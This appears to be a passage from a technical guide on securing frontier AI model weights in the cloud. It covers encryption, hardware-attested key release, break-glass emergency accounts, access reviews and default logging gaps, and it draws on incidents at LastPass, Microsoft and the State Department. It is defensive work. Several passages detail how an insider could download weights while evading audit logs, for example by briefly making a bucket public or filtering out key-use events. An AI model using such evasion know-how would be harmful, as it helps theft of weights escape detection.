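The ICO concluded that LastPass should have let the engineer open the vault only from company-managed devices. It accepted that this would not have removed the risk, since the first break-in involved a company laptop. For model weights, a better rule would be to keep the bucket's credentials and the means to decrypt its contents from ever being in the same person's vault or laptop. Under on-request access, an engineer would have neither until they asked.

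One layer of LastPass's encryption did protect customers' passwords. LastPass encrypted each customer's passwords under a key derived from that customer's master password, which LastPass never had, and the ICO found no evidence that the attacker had read them. A frontier developer can't copy this arrangement directly, because its servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. The means to decrypt them must therefore exist somewhere in its systems.

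### Copies and signed links

S3 decrypts a file before sending it, so a copy downloaded to a researcher's disk still works after the company withdraws the researcher's permission or even deletes the master key. Similarly, if an inference server has stored decrypted weights on its disk, anyone who can open a snapshot (a saved image) of that disk can read the weights without permission to use the original bucket or its key.

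Copies that stay in the cloud can also end up under weaker rules. AWS lets authorised administrators replicate certain keys to another region, where the company has to maintain a second key policy. Setting the company's key as the default in S3 still lets a user upload a file encrypted under a different key. An example bucket rule from AWS prevents this by rejecting any upload not encrypted under the chosen key. The rule doesn't affect files already in the bucket, so a company that adopts it late has to find and re-encrypt the old ones.

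*Signed links*, which are web addresses that contain their own permission, need no copying. Anyone who has the address can use it without signing in. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because AWS's signed links open encrypted and unencrypted files in the same way.

The 38 TB exposure at Microsoft came from such a link, which the company's AI researchers had used to share image-recognition models on GitHub, a public site for code. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, describes it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The link gave "full control" over the entire storage account when it should have given only read access to a few model files, so anyone with the link could also delete or overwrite files.

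The researchers published the link on 20 July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it was due to expire, someone extended it to 6 October 2051. The link had been public for almost three years when Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft revoked it two days later, and both companies disclosed the incident that September.

The exposed workstation backups belonged to two employees and also contained more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) described the two as former employees and concluded that the exposure had put no customer data or other internal services at risk. Nobody has reported that the account held frontier weights, but a checkpoint on either workstation could have become public in the same way, through a backup its owner had probably forgotten.

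Full control would also have let an attacker replace the shared models with malicious versions. Model files in that format can run code when someone loads them, so the replacements could have infected the people who downloaded them. A developer should guard permission to write to a weights bucket as carefully as permission to read from it.

Links of this type are hard to manage. When a user creates one, the browser downloads the storage account's master credential, called the account key, and signs the link on the user's machine. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, keeps no record of this, so an administrator who inspects the account sees only that it is private. According to Wiz, the only way to cancel a link is to replace the account key, which also breaks every other link signed with it. Microsoft's scanner, which searched public code for these links, did find this one, but the company had wrongly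 marked the result as a false alarm.

If a four-hour on-request grant lets an engineer download the account key, they can create a link that works for decades after the grant ends. An intruder using the engineer's session could do the same and would not need another grant.

Wiz recommends blocking permission to download account keys and then replacing the existing keys, which cancels all the old links. Staff can still create a different type of link, which Azure ties to their identity and limits to seven days. Microsoft advises limiting links to one hour or less and to the files and actions the recipient needs. Wiz also suggests a separate storage account for anything the company shares with outsiders, so that an overly permissive link exposes only files meant for them. For closed weights, the simplest policy is to allow no signed links, though researchers must then give each collaborator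 their own access.

### Releasing the key only to verified hardware

All these arrangements decide which account may use the key. They don't check the machine that receives the weights, whose administrators could copy them from its memory. Hardware-conditioned key release adds a check on the machine itself, known as attestation:

1. When the machine starts, its processor records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
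2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret built into the chip.
3. The KMS checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on an approved list.
4. If both checks pass, the KMS releases the data key in a form that only that machine's protected memory can open.

The machine then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, which its own administrators can't read. A thief with a stolen account would still need an approved machine running approved software to get the key. This would also help protect the weights from a cloud provider's staff, who control the machines but not the approved list.

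Anyone who can edit the approved list could still add a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, so the list needs the same protection as the key policy. The list also creates a new way to lock everyone out, because every software update changes the fingerprint, and the servers can't load the model if nobody updates the list first. The arrangement suits inference servers better than experiments, since it would be hard to use for researchers who need to inspect or change the weights directly.

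In 2024 OpenAI set a goal that only authorised parties' GPUs should be able to decrypt the weights. It called the technology "nascent" because the first GPU versions were only just reaching the market. It also warned that similar protection for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities and that the GPU versions would probably have flaws too. As of October 2026, cloud providers rent out GPUs with this feature, but there is still little public evidence that it protects a frontier model across all the servers that run it. A developer that adopts it should therefore keep its other controls in place.

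## What happens when the approval system fails?

These controls can also keep out honest staff. An approval service can crash, a deny rule can block the wrong people, and servers running new software can't load a model until someone adds that software to the approved list. A company therefore needs another way in, but anyone who can use it can bypass the usual safeguards on the weights.

### How a company locks itself out

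Most approval systems depend on an *identity provider*, the service that confirms who people are when they sign in. If it goes down, engineers may be unable to reach the servers they need to repair. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes this circular dependency. Smaller faults can have the same result. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* gives the examples of an administrator accidentally changing the link between the identity provider and the cloud, or letting the certificate behind it expire.

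A bad access rule can lock people out even when every system is running normally. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of a book by Google staff, recommends keeping a way to bypass the authorisation system in case a faulty update wrongly denies access on a large scale.

On-request access can also deadlock. Microsoft's current guidance on emergency accounts describes a company whose top administrators are all eligible for their roles but need approval to activate them. If the company has named no approvers, or has since removed them all, Microsoft's product uses the active administrators as the default approvers. No administrators are active, so nobody can approve a request. A company that has thoroughly removed standing privilege is more exposed to this than one that has carelessly left some in place.

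Attackers can also disable the normal access route. AWS's *Break glass access* lists two reasons for emergency access: a security incident at the identity provider and the loss of a company's entire cloud team. If an intruder is in the approval tool, the company has to shut it down through a route the intruder doesn't control.

### Why the way back in is a standing privilege

A *break-glass account* is an emergency account that works when the normal approval route does not. Microsoft tells companies to give these accounts the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole identity system, and to exempt them from any sign-in policy that could block them. It also tells companies to make the role permanently active. If the role needed approval, the account could not use it when the approval system failed.

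Two such accounts hold 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 privilege-hours a year, about nine times the 1,920 held by the forty researchers in the earlier example. The comparison slightly overstates the risk, because a remote intruder can't use a credential locked in a safe. But a time limit on the role can't protect these accounts, so the company has to control who can reach the credential and make sure others notice when someone uses it.

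Google's engineers conclude that emergency credentials have to remain valid for longer than any expected outage, despite the extra risk. They call short-term credentials a "time bomb" if an outage lasts longer than the credentials do.

### Building the account

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in its cloud and don't rely on any other system for sign-in. AWS recommends a separate cloud account used only for emergencies. The company should create its emergency roles in advance, because the services that create roles may also be down.

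The accounts also need a strong sign-in method, and Microsoft has changed its advice on this. In June 2024, Microsoft said companies usually split an emergency password into two or three parts, write them on separate pieces of paper and lock them in separate fireproof safes. It told companies to exempt the accounts from the multifactor rule that applied to other administrators and use a different mechanism.

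That October, Microsoft began requiring multifactor authentication for administrators who sign in to its main management websites. A year later it began extending the rule to command-line tools and other software that creates, changes or deletes cloud resources. Emergency accounts are not exempt. Companies could postpone the second phase until July 2026 but could not opt out. They can still ask Microsoft to lift it temporarily, but only a Global Administrator can make the request, so a company whose Global Administrators are all locked out can't use this option. The second phase doesn't cover read-only operations, so a company that wants a second factor before anyone reads weights has to require it separately.

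For emergency access, Microsoft now recommends a digital certificate or a passkey, a cryptographic credential that can be kept on a small hardware device. The method should differ from the one administrators use every day, so that one fault doesn't disable both. A hardware key is much harder to steal remotely than a password, but it can't be split between two safes as a password can. A company that keeps a complete key in each safe will still have one after a fire at either site, but a thief needs to open only one safe.

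The new rule does not apply to programs. Merill (2025), in *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account*, proposes giving a program's identity the Global Administrator role as a second fallback. The identity's private key would never leave a hardware device, and every sign-in would raise an alert. Merill's poll drew 817 votes and no clear consensus. A company that holds frontier weights would have another permanent administrator to guard, which seems worth accepting only if that identity can't decrypt the weights.

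Several other measures limit what a thief could do with the credential, or help the company notice the theft:

- **Location.** Microsoft requires a designated secure workstation. Barrett and colleagues go further and allow emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical controls.
- **Alarm.** In Microsoft's example, a single sign-in triggers an alert of the highest severity to other administrators. AWS suggests alerting the security team when someone uses the account without a declared emergency. The alert should not depend on the system that has failed, and the emergency account should have no power to delete its own logs.
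- **Session length.** The credential has to last, but each session can be short. With a one-hour limit, someone who walks away from an open session leaves it usable for an hour at most, and an engineer who needs longer can sign in again.
- **Changes after use.** The company should replace any password or PIN that people learned during the emergency. It should also look for new administrators or sign-in devices that someone added during the session, because those would survive the change.
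- **Written review.** Microsoft asks reviewers to decide whether each use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, then check in the logs that the person's actions fitted that purpose. The reviewer should be someone who took no part.

Microsoft also recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. People get little practice at restoring systems that rarely fail. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's internal password manager collapsed in 2012 after thousands of employees learned that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed. The password manager had never failed in five years, and the engineer on call had no experience of restoring it.

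Microsoft advises companies to warn their monitoring staff before a drill. This avoids a false alarm, but it also means the drill can't show whether those staff would respond to a real alarm. An occasional unannounced drill would also test their response.

### Which emergencies require reading the weights?

A person who repairs a storage system rarely needs to see what is in it. These are the emergencies a frontier developer would most likely have to plan for:

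| Emergency | Repair | How an intruder could misuse the same power |
|---|---|---|
| The identity provider is down | Sign in without it and restore the link | Link an identity provider of their own |
| A deny rule blocks the inference servers | Restore the bucket's previous rules | Open the bucket to another account |
| No approver is available | Appoint one | Appoint an accomplice |
| An intruder controls the approval tool | Shut it down and cancel its grants | Lock out honest staff |
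| Someone has disabled the key | Enable it again | Restore decryption for an account they already control |
| Updated servers fail the hardware check | Add the new software to the approved list | Approve software that copies the weights |
| A weight file is damaged | Have a program restore a backup | Restore it to a bucket with weaker rules |

None of these repairs requires a person to read a weight file. Other repairs might, such as when an engineer has to fix a damaged checkpoint by hand because there is no good backup. That job can usually wait until the approval system is working again, since a two-day delay does far less harm than the theft of a model.

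The emergency accounts should therefore be able to repair access rules but not to decrypt. As the last column shows, this is not enough by itself, because someone who can change the rules can allow another account to decrypt. One solution is to have two repair accounts with different custodians, one for the bucket and the identity system and the other for the key. An intruder who obtains one of them faces the same barrier as a dishonest bucket administrator on a normal day. This doesn't work if the identity system also controls who may use the key, since a Global Administrator could then grant both permissions.

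Repairs can be restricted further, to fixed commands. Google uses "safe proxies", tools that run only a fixed set of commands and require a second person's approval for the risky ones. A command that restores yesterday's bucket rules is much less dangerous than an open administrator session. It also leaves a clearer record, since logging that someone opened a session reveals little about what they did in it, as Barrett and colleagues note. A fixed command can't deal with a failure that nobody foresaw, so the company still needs a broader account, under stricter custody, as a last resort.

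### Root accounts and locked keys

AWS describes two ways to enter the dedicated emergency account. Each emergency administrator can have a personal login, which shows who signed in but leaves the company with several long-lived passwords to protect. Or the administrators can share the account's root user (its owner login), which has only one set of credentials, but the company then has to check its password vault's records to learn who retrieved them.

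The process for resetting a root password needs as much protection as the password itself. AWS suggests using an email list and a shared phone number that security administrators monitor. An intruder who controls both could try to reset the credentials even if they are locked in a safe.

The most powerful root user belongs to the organisation's management account, which AWS uses as an emergency route into all the company's other accounts. This one login can reach a developer's bucket, keys and logs even if they are in three separate accounts with three teams. Using it should require more people than using an ordinary repair account.

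A key administrator can re-enable a disabled key or cancel a scheduled deletion. But if the key policy names only people or roles that no longer exist, the company may have to wait for AWS Support to restore access.

A developer can prepare for an approval system failure by naming an emergency role in the key policy from the start. The role should be able to edit the policy but not to decrypt. Its credentials should be divided among several people, because anyone who can edit the policy could add permission to decrypt. The developer should also ask AWS in advance what proof its support staff would require, since an impostor might try to gain access through them.

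### How many people should hold the credential?

Under divided custody, several people each hold part of a credential, and a set number of them must act together. The old practice of splitting a password into three parts requires all three people. It also weakens the password, because anyone who has two parts of a 16-character password has only five or six characters left to guess.

*Secret sharing*, a mathematical technique, avoids both problems. A company can split a secret into three shares so that any two reproduce it and one alone reveals nothing. It can't split a hardware key this way, but it can split the PIN that unlocks the key.

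Suppose each custodian is reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 rule works if exactly two are reachable or all three are:

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 = 89.6%

A 3-of-5 rule works if three, four or five are reachable:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

The last column below reuses the earlier assumption that each person has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, again independently.

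| Rule | Chance of reaching enough custodians | Colluders needed | Chance that enough are compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 96.0% | 1 | 4.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 3 | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 3 | 0.008% |

The 3-of-5 rule is better than 2-of-3 on both counts, but it requires two more people to train, include in drills and replace when they leave, and assembling three people takes longer than assembling two. Its advantage also depends on each custodian being reachable more than half the time. If each were reachable exactly half the time, both rules would succeed 50% of the time, and if custodians were reachable less often than that, 3-of-5 would succeed less often than 2-of-3.

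Whether custodians become unavailable independently matters more than the choice between these two rules. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an emergency, such as an earthquake or a phone network failure, cuts off all the custodians at once. The 3-of-5 rule then succeeds 0.95 × 94.2% = 89.5% of the time, which is no better than the 2-of-3 rule without that risk. The custodians should live in different places and have more than one way to communicate. They should also not all keep their shares on company laptops, because Barrett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can compromise one centrally managed workstation may be able to compromise many.

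The custodians can also make mistakes together. A summary of *Care and Feeding of HSMs* (Pelis, 2025), a talk on the hardware modules that store encryption keys, mentions a group of custodians who locked themselves out after a typing error and lost every key. A developer should rehearse with a key that protects nothing important and keep a tested way to recover the real one.

### When the emergency route becomes routine

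Engineers under pressure will be tempted to use the emergency route whenever it is faster. AWS lists this as a common failure, noting that people find it easier to make a change directly than to submit it through the normal pipeline. Barrett and colleagues warn that without careful auditing, emergency access can become an "everyday occurrence". Emarsys comes close to making it routine by design, because its rule gives on-call staff full access without approval.

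There is little public data on how often staff use emergency access to bypass approval. Google calls temporary grants for its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no number. Beekley and Bird (2022) report in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that their team at Google halved its manual access to live systems in a year, after it began enforcing stricter rules. That figure counts changes that a colleague had approved, so it doesn't show how often anyone bypassed approval. Google also estimates that about 13% of the outages it evaluated would have been avoidable or milder under a rule that allows only automated changes, changes checked by software, and audited emergency access. This is a good reason to limit manual changes, but it is Google's own estimate and doesn't measure how often staff use emergency access.

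Google's main countermeasure is to require approval even in most emergencies, including a colleague's agreement for emergency access to its most critical services. The one exception is for lockouts, and Google stores the login keys for it offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Beekley and Bird's team may bypass approval only if an incident needs an immediate change, the usual tools can't make it, the approval process is unavailable, and the person is entitled to work on that system. Someone from another team then asks for the reason.

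Frequent use of emergency access often means that a tool is missing. Barrett and colleagues suggest that teams discuss each week's emergency access together, partly so that they can build a safer way to do the same job. Teammates may also notice when a colleague keeps opening something they don't need. For weights, a developer could expect no emergency access outside drills and have a senior security manager explain each exception in writing.

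An attacker might also cause the emergency. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* lists denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, among the events that can make normal sign-in unavailable. An intruder could disable the approval service this way, wait for staff to open a session with the hardware key from the safe, and take over that session. If the session can only repair access rules for the bucket, the intruder still can't decrypt the weights.

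## What can access reviews and logs reveal?

Companies use an *access review*, a periodic check of who holds or may request each privilege, to look for emergency accounts, approver roles and eligibility-list entries that are no longer needed. The review shows who could have read the weights on a particular day. To find out who actually read them, the company needs a *data-access log*, which records each read of a stored file and each use of a key.

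### Who should be on the list

Under on-request access, hardly anyone can read the bucket at a given moment, so a review of current access would miss most of the people who matter. A useful list has at least six kinds of entry:

| Entry | What the reviewer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| People with standing access | Could on-request access replace it? |
| People eligible to request access | Do they still work on the project, and when did they last make a request? |
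| Programs | Which job uses this workload identity, and who can run code under it? |
| Approvers | Do they understand the work, and are they independent of the people who ask them? |
| Emergency accounts | Who holds each part of the credential, and when was the last drill? |
| People who can change the rules | Why do they need this power over the bucket, the key or the identity system? |

One person can rarely answer all of these questions. A manager knows who has left the project but may not know what a workload identity does. Microsoft gives an example of a three-stage review. Users first say whether they still need access, managers then decide about those who said yes, and the group's owner reviews only the people who remain. Later reviewers can't see the earlier decisions, so they can't copy them. The first stage is an easy way to remove people who have moved on, but an intruder who controls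 an account will say yes.

Reviews are also slow. Microsoft's tool takes a snapshot of the list when a review opens, and removals take effect only when the review period ends, even if the reviewer decides on the first day. Suppose a company reviews its list every 90 days and gives reviewers ten days to respond. Someone who joins the list the day after a review opens won't appear in a review until 89 days later, and will stay on the list for another ten days even if rejected, for a total of 99 days. Monthly reviews would cut the total to about 39 days, but reviewers would have to answer the same questions twelve times a year.

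Some people keep their access even after a reviewer rejects them. Microsoft says its access review tool can't remove someone whose membership comes from a group inside another group, or from a group that the company manages on its own servers and copies into Entra. The company then has a record of the rejection, but the person can still request access to the weights, so someone has to check afterwards that each removal happened.

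### When nobody answers

In Microsoft's access reviews, administrators choose what happens to people whom no reviewer has judged. The software can leave their access unchanged, approve it, remove it, or follow its own recommendation. Under either of the first two settings, everyone on the list keeps access if the reviewer ignores the review. A reviewer can also answer "Don't know", which also leaves access in place.

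For weights, removal is the better default. A researcher who loses eligibility has to apply again, which is annoying but not dangerous. Emergency accounts need different treatment, because automatic removal could lock the company out. The security team should keep contacting the people responsible for those accounts until they answer.

A reviewer who approves everything is harder to spot than one who never replies. Microsoft has called access reviews "often a checkbox exercise" in which long lists with little context lead reviewers to approve access without checking it. This is plausible, but Microsoft gave no figures and was promoting an AI agent to help reviewers. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a third-party tracker, shows that Microsoft removed references to the agent from its governance documentation on 1 April 2026.

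A company can test whether its own reviewers approve access without checking it. The security team could add ten accounts to a review that nobody can sign in to, each with an owner who plainly has no need for the weights. If a reviewer approves eight of them, that reviewer's other approvals are weak evidence that those accounts need access.

### Removing privileges that nobody uses

Software can also use people's activity to estimate whether they need access. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* describes recommendations to remove people who haven't signed in for 30 days, or whose access differs from that of others in the same reporting structure. An administrator can set the software to apply these recommendations to anyone the reviewers skipped.

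Sign-ins are a poor measure of whether someone still uses model weights. An engineer who signs in every morning to read her email looks active even if she hasn't opened a checkpoint for a year. The date she was last granted access to the weights would be more useful.

Even that measure can remove people who still need access. If the forty researchers in the earlier example each make requests at random times, averaging one a month, a rule that removes anyone who has gone 30 days without a request would remove about 15 of them. A 90-day rule would remove about two.

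Automatic removal of unused permissions works worst for those that are necessary but rarely used. If staff test an emergency account every 90 days, it has been idle for more than 30 days during two-thirds of that time. A program that restores archived models may run only once in two years. The company should exempt such cases from automatic removal, name someone responsible for each, and use drills to confirm that the access still works and is still needed. Usage records can also make access look needed when it isn't, as when an intruder uses a stolen account every week.

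Access reviews miss any access that was both granted and removed between two reviews. The identity administrator described earlier, who removes the permission after the download, could finish within an hour over a fast link, and only a log would show the access.

### What the clouds record by default

An investigator would want to see each read of a weight file, each use of the key, each change to the access rules and each grant. Cloud providers record changes much more readily than reads:

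| Event | Does AWS log it by default? | Does Google Cloud log it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads a stored file | No | No |
| Someone decrypts with the master key | Yes, but an administrator can filter it out | No |
| Someone changes an access rule or key policy | Yes | Yes, and nobody can switch this off |

A grant usually appears in the log as a changed access rule.

AWS's *Logging data events* classes the download of an S3 file as a "data event", which CloudTrail records only if a company turns this on and pays extra. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that logs of data reads are also off by default, except for BigQuery, a data-analysis service, because they can become very large. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes decryption as a read, so by default a Google customer has no record of keys being used to decrypt data either.

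Azure puts file reads in a log category named StorageRead. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* says that Azure doesn't collect or store these logs until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", and a Microsoft support answer adds that the customer has to do this for each resource and each category. A new storage account for an experiment may therefore have no read log even if the account that holds the main weights has one.

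Cost is a weak reason not to log reads of model weights. AWS lets a company log reads for chosen buckets only, and a bucket that servers read a few times a day produces far fewer events than the storage behind a busy website.

Some gaps remain after a company has turned on logging. Google Cloud writes no audit logs for files that anyone may open without signing in. An administrator could make the weights bucket public, download the files from home and make the bucket private again, and the logs would show the rule changes but not the downloads. Any rule change that makes the bucket public should trigger an alarm immediately. On AWS, a refused attempt to use the encryption key from another company's account appears only in that other account's log. Reading a snapshot of a server's disk through AWS's direct interface is a separate kind of data event, so a company that logs only its buckets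 would miss it.

### One record for a thousand files

On AWS, the log of key use is the closest thing to a record of file reads that a company gets by default. If each of a checkpoint's 1,000 files has its own data key, downloading them all produces 1,000 decryption events, each containing the file's name.

The bucket-level keys mentioned earlier eliminate most of those events. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester so that the log shows the requester had access to it. The 1,000 events can therefore shrink to one, which names only the bucket. AWS counts callers as different requesters if they use different roles or accounts, or the same role with different restrictions. An intruder who uses the same role as an honest researcher may therefore add no event while S3 still holds the key.

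S3 also doesn't check later reads against the key policy as long as they use the bucket-level key. If a company withdraws someone's permission to use the master key but forgets to remove their access to the bucket, that person may be able to keep reading from it for a limited time.

AWS says the setting saves money for programs that open millions or billions of files. A weights bucket has far fewer, so leaving it off adds little to a developer's bill. A developer that keeps it on needs the file-read log to see which checkpoint someone took.

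Administrators can also lose the record of key use when they cut logging costs. AWS's *Logging management events* states that encryption, decryption and data key creation make up more than 99% of KMS events, and explains how to exclude them by logging only "write" events. The log still shows that someone disabled a key, but not that someone used it to decrypt the weights.

### Matching reads to grants

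Suppose a developer stores a 1 TB checkpoint as 1,000 files of 1 GB each and logs every read. An inference server reads all 1,000 files when it starts, as does an engineer copying the checkpoint for a release or a thief stealing it. If servers start twenty times a day, they produce 20,000 reads, and a theft raises that day's total by only 5%, the same as one extra server start.

Other details separate the three cases much better:

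| | Server start | Engineer's release job | Thief with the engineer's stolen session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Identity | The servers' workload identity | The engineer | The engineer |
| Destination | A known inference server | The machine used for releases | An unfamiliar address |
| Time | Just after a deployment or restart | During the scheduled release | Whenever it suits the thief |
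| Matching record | A server start | An open grant for this checkpoint | None, or a grant for other work |

A program can make the comparison automatically:

1. Group the reads by account, address and session.
2. For a workload identity, look for a server start or scheduled job at that time and address.
3. For a person, look for a grant that covers that checkpoint at that time, and check the address.
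4. Raise an alarm for any group without a match.

Twenty server starts a day produce 7,300 groups a year, and the forty researchers' grants add 480. If 1% of these fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a new server whose address nobody has added to the list, the security team gets about 78 false alarms a year, which is few enough to investigate each one.

Matching also catches approval-system failures described earlier. If an AWS session stays open after its grant expires, any later read in that session lacks an open grant. If an administrator quietly gives a second account permission to read the bucket, that account's reads lack one too. Reads under an emergency account also have no grant, so the program should compare them with the company's record of declared emergencies.

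Logs do not always show where a copy of the weights went. Google Cloud usually logs the caller's network address, but replaces it with a placeholder if the caller is a virtual machine in another organisation and has no external address. A thief could rent such a machine to hide the destination. Machines in the developer's own organisation appear with their real internal addresses, so the placeholder is a good reason to raise an alarm.

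If an intruder uses the engineer's own work machine during a grant she honestly requested, the activity will match on every line of the table. The number of reads is useful again here, because the company knows how many the job requires. If one release takes 1,000 reads and the log shows 2,000, somebody should ask why. The storage log won't reveal a thief who copies the weights from a running server's memory, because the server has already made its 1,000 legitimate reads. The company would have to notice the data leaving the server.

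### Protecting logs from administrators

Cloud providers only partly prevent administrators from hiding a theft. Google Cloud customers can't disable the log of rule changes, but they can disable the log of reads. On AWS, anyone with permission to change a log's settings can exclude all events from the Key Management Service (KMS), and including them again later doesn't recover the events the log missed. AWS logs the exclusion, which should trigger an alarm. CloudTrail's separate Event history still shows the KMS events because nobody can exclude them from it, but it never includes file reads.

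The usual solution is to send a copy of every log to a separate account run by people who have no power over the weights. Storage that prevents files from being deleted or overwritten before a set date protects the copy even from them. Access to the logs should also be limited, since they show an intruder where the weights are and who can open them. Google Cloud requires a more powerful role to view the log of reads than the log of rule changes. On AWS, a company can encrypt its log files with its own key, whose policy controls who may use it, according to AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores*. That key should have different administrators from the one that protects the weights.

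Copying logs elsewhere can fail without anyone noticing. If a Google Cloud customer routes its log of changed rules to another project, that project doesn't store the entries until someone sets up a further rule there. To detect such failures, a program can read a small, harmless file in the weights bucket every hour. If the read doesn't appear in the separate account soon afterwards, the logging has stopped.

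The company needs to keep its access-review records, as well as the grants that Google deletes after 30 days, long enough to investigate an old intrusion. Since 15 August 2025, Entra has made only the last 12 months of access-review data available (Microsoft, 2025). If a company discovers an intruder after two years, it will know who approved the stolen account's access only if it exported those records before they became unavailable.

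### How the State Department noticed the 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, intruders read Microsoft cloud email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks. The review links the intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

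The intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the credentials a service accepts as proof that a user has already signed in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open government departments' mailboxes too. A forged token bypasses the sign-in, so requiring approval or a second factor there doesn't stop the attacker. But the intruders still had to open the emails. CISA later recreated that part of the attack and concluded that they could not have avoided creating entries in a log called MailItemsAccessed.

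Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The State Department had one, but few if any of the other victims did. The department's security staff had listed every application that opened mailboxes, recorded how each normally behaved, and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag departures from the pattern. The department noticed unusual activity on 15 June and saw several alerts from the rule the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day.

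The State Department told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, so it noticed them after about two days. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft later supplied logs showing that the intruders had first read Commerce data on 6 June, 17 days before the warning. Microsoft switched on the premium log for Commerce but could not supply past entries because it had never collected them.

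Organisations that bought the log still had to analyse it, but the Board heard that few did so in detail and that smaller ones would find this difficult. It recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge. Microsoft had already agreed in July 2023 to offer the enhanced logging free, after lawmakers criticised it for charging extra, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

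The case involved email, and the warning signs for weights would be different. But the log used to detect these intruders has a close equivalent for weights, the log of file reads, which AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all still leave off by default for storage buckets. A developer that turns it on only after an incident will, like the Commerce Department, have no such log of the intrusion itself.

### Acting before the copy is complete

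Logs can help stop a theft only if someone acts on them before the copying is complete. The State Department detected the intrusion quickly, but the intruders still opened six more accounts there between 21 and 24 June, when Microsoft invalidated the stolen key. They took about 60,000 of the department's emails in all. At LastPass, the first alert came only after the copying had ended.

An alarm may leave very little time to stop a theft of weights. Suppose it arrives five minutes after the first unmatched read, and the security team takes another 20 minutes to investigate and block the account. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the thief would have finished copying a 1 TB checkpoint about 12 minutes before the block. If the company limits outgoing data to 100 megabits per second, the thief would have less than 19 GB by then, or about 2% of the model.

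AWS also passes the events it logs to EventBridge, a service that can start a program when a particular event arrives. That program could block the account after its first unmatched read, faster than a person could respond.

The rate of false alarms determines where automatic blocking is practical. On the figures above, it would wrongly interrupt a researcher about five times a year, which seems tolerable. On the inference servers, it would wrongly interrupt the service about 73 times a year. A developer could reasonably block people automatically and have a person review alarms about servers first, but would then rely on the limit on outgoing data to give that person enough time to respond.

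## How should programs and AI agents that read weights be granted access?

Inference servers caused about 73 of the 78 false alarms in the last example, because they read the weights far more often than people do. The servers use a workload identity, which usually has standing privilege, so a company can move every researcher to on-request access and still have an account that can read its best model at any hour.

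### Why nobody approves a server start

A server loads the weights each time it starts, for example when traffic rises or after a machine crashes at 3 a.m. A training job reads its last checkpoint when it restarts after a hardware failure. If a person had to approve each server start, a company with twenty starts a day would need 7,300 approvals a year, compared with 480 for the forty researchers. If each approval took half an hour, servers would wait 3,650 hours a year. The approver would also have nothing to judge, since every request would have the same reason.

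Programs often use credentials that expire within hours. The program renews them automatically for as long as its identity exists, so this isn't on-request access. Short-lived credentials still help, because a thief who copies one can use it only briefly.

The servers' identity can read the weights for all 8,760 hours of the year, while the researchers' grants total 1,920 hours. The servers therefore hold 82% of the combined privilege-hours. Removing every person's eligibility would not reduce the servers' access.

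A company could instead have the system that starts each server give that server read permission for 20 minutes, enough to load a 1 TB model over a fast link. That cuts the total to about 2,430 hours. But an intruder who controls the shared identity would wait little more than an hour for the next start, so the time limit alone achieves little. The limit works much better if each permission is valid only on the machine that is starting. The company also has to keep the issuing system running, because servers can't load the model without it.

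### Changing a job to get its access

Someone who isn't allowed to read the weights may be able to change a program that can read them. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. SC Media's *How the ‘Confused Deputy Problem’ has made a comeback* recounts Hardy's example, in which users could not write to certain billing files, but the compiler, a program that translates code, could. A user could name a billing file as the output file, which the compiler would then overwrite. The column's modern example is an automation script that runs under an account with broad permissions and passes on whatever a user with fewer permissions types.

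Jobs that read weights offer several openings of this kind:

| What someone can change | How they could misuse it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The job's code | Add an instruction to copy the weights | A second person reviews every change |
| The image (the software package that the machine runs) | Substitute one with extra code | Machines accept only images that the pipeline built from reviewed code |
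| The configuration | Send checkpoints to a bucket with weaker rules | Review settings like code; let the job write only to approved buckets |
| The identity assigned to a job | Run their own program as an inference server | Let very few people assign that identity |
| A job that is already running | Open a command line inside it | Require a grant, as for reading the weights |

The benefit of code review depends on who may review. Suppose sixty engineers can change the inference servers' code, and an intruder again has a 2% chance of compromising each account in a year. If any engineer can release a change alone, the intruder has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of getting a usable account. If any other engineer among the sixty can approve the change, the intruder needs two accounts, and the chance falls to about 34%.

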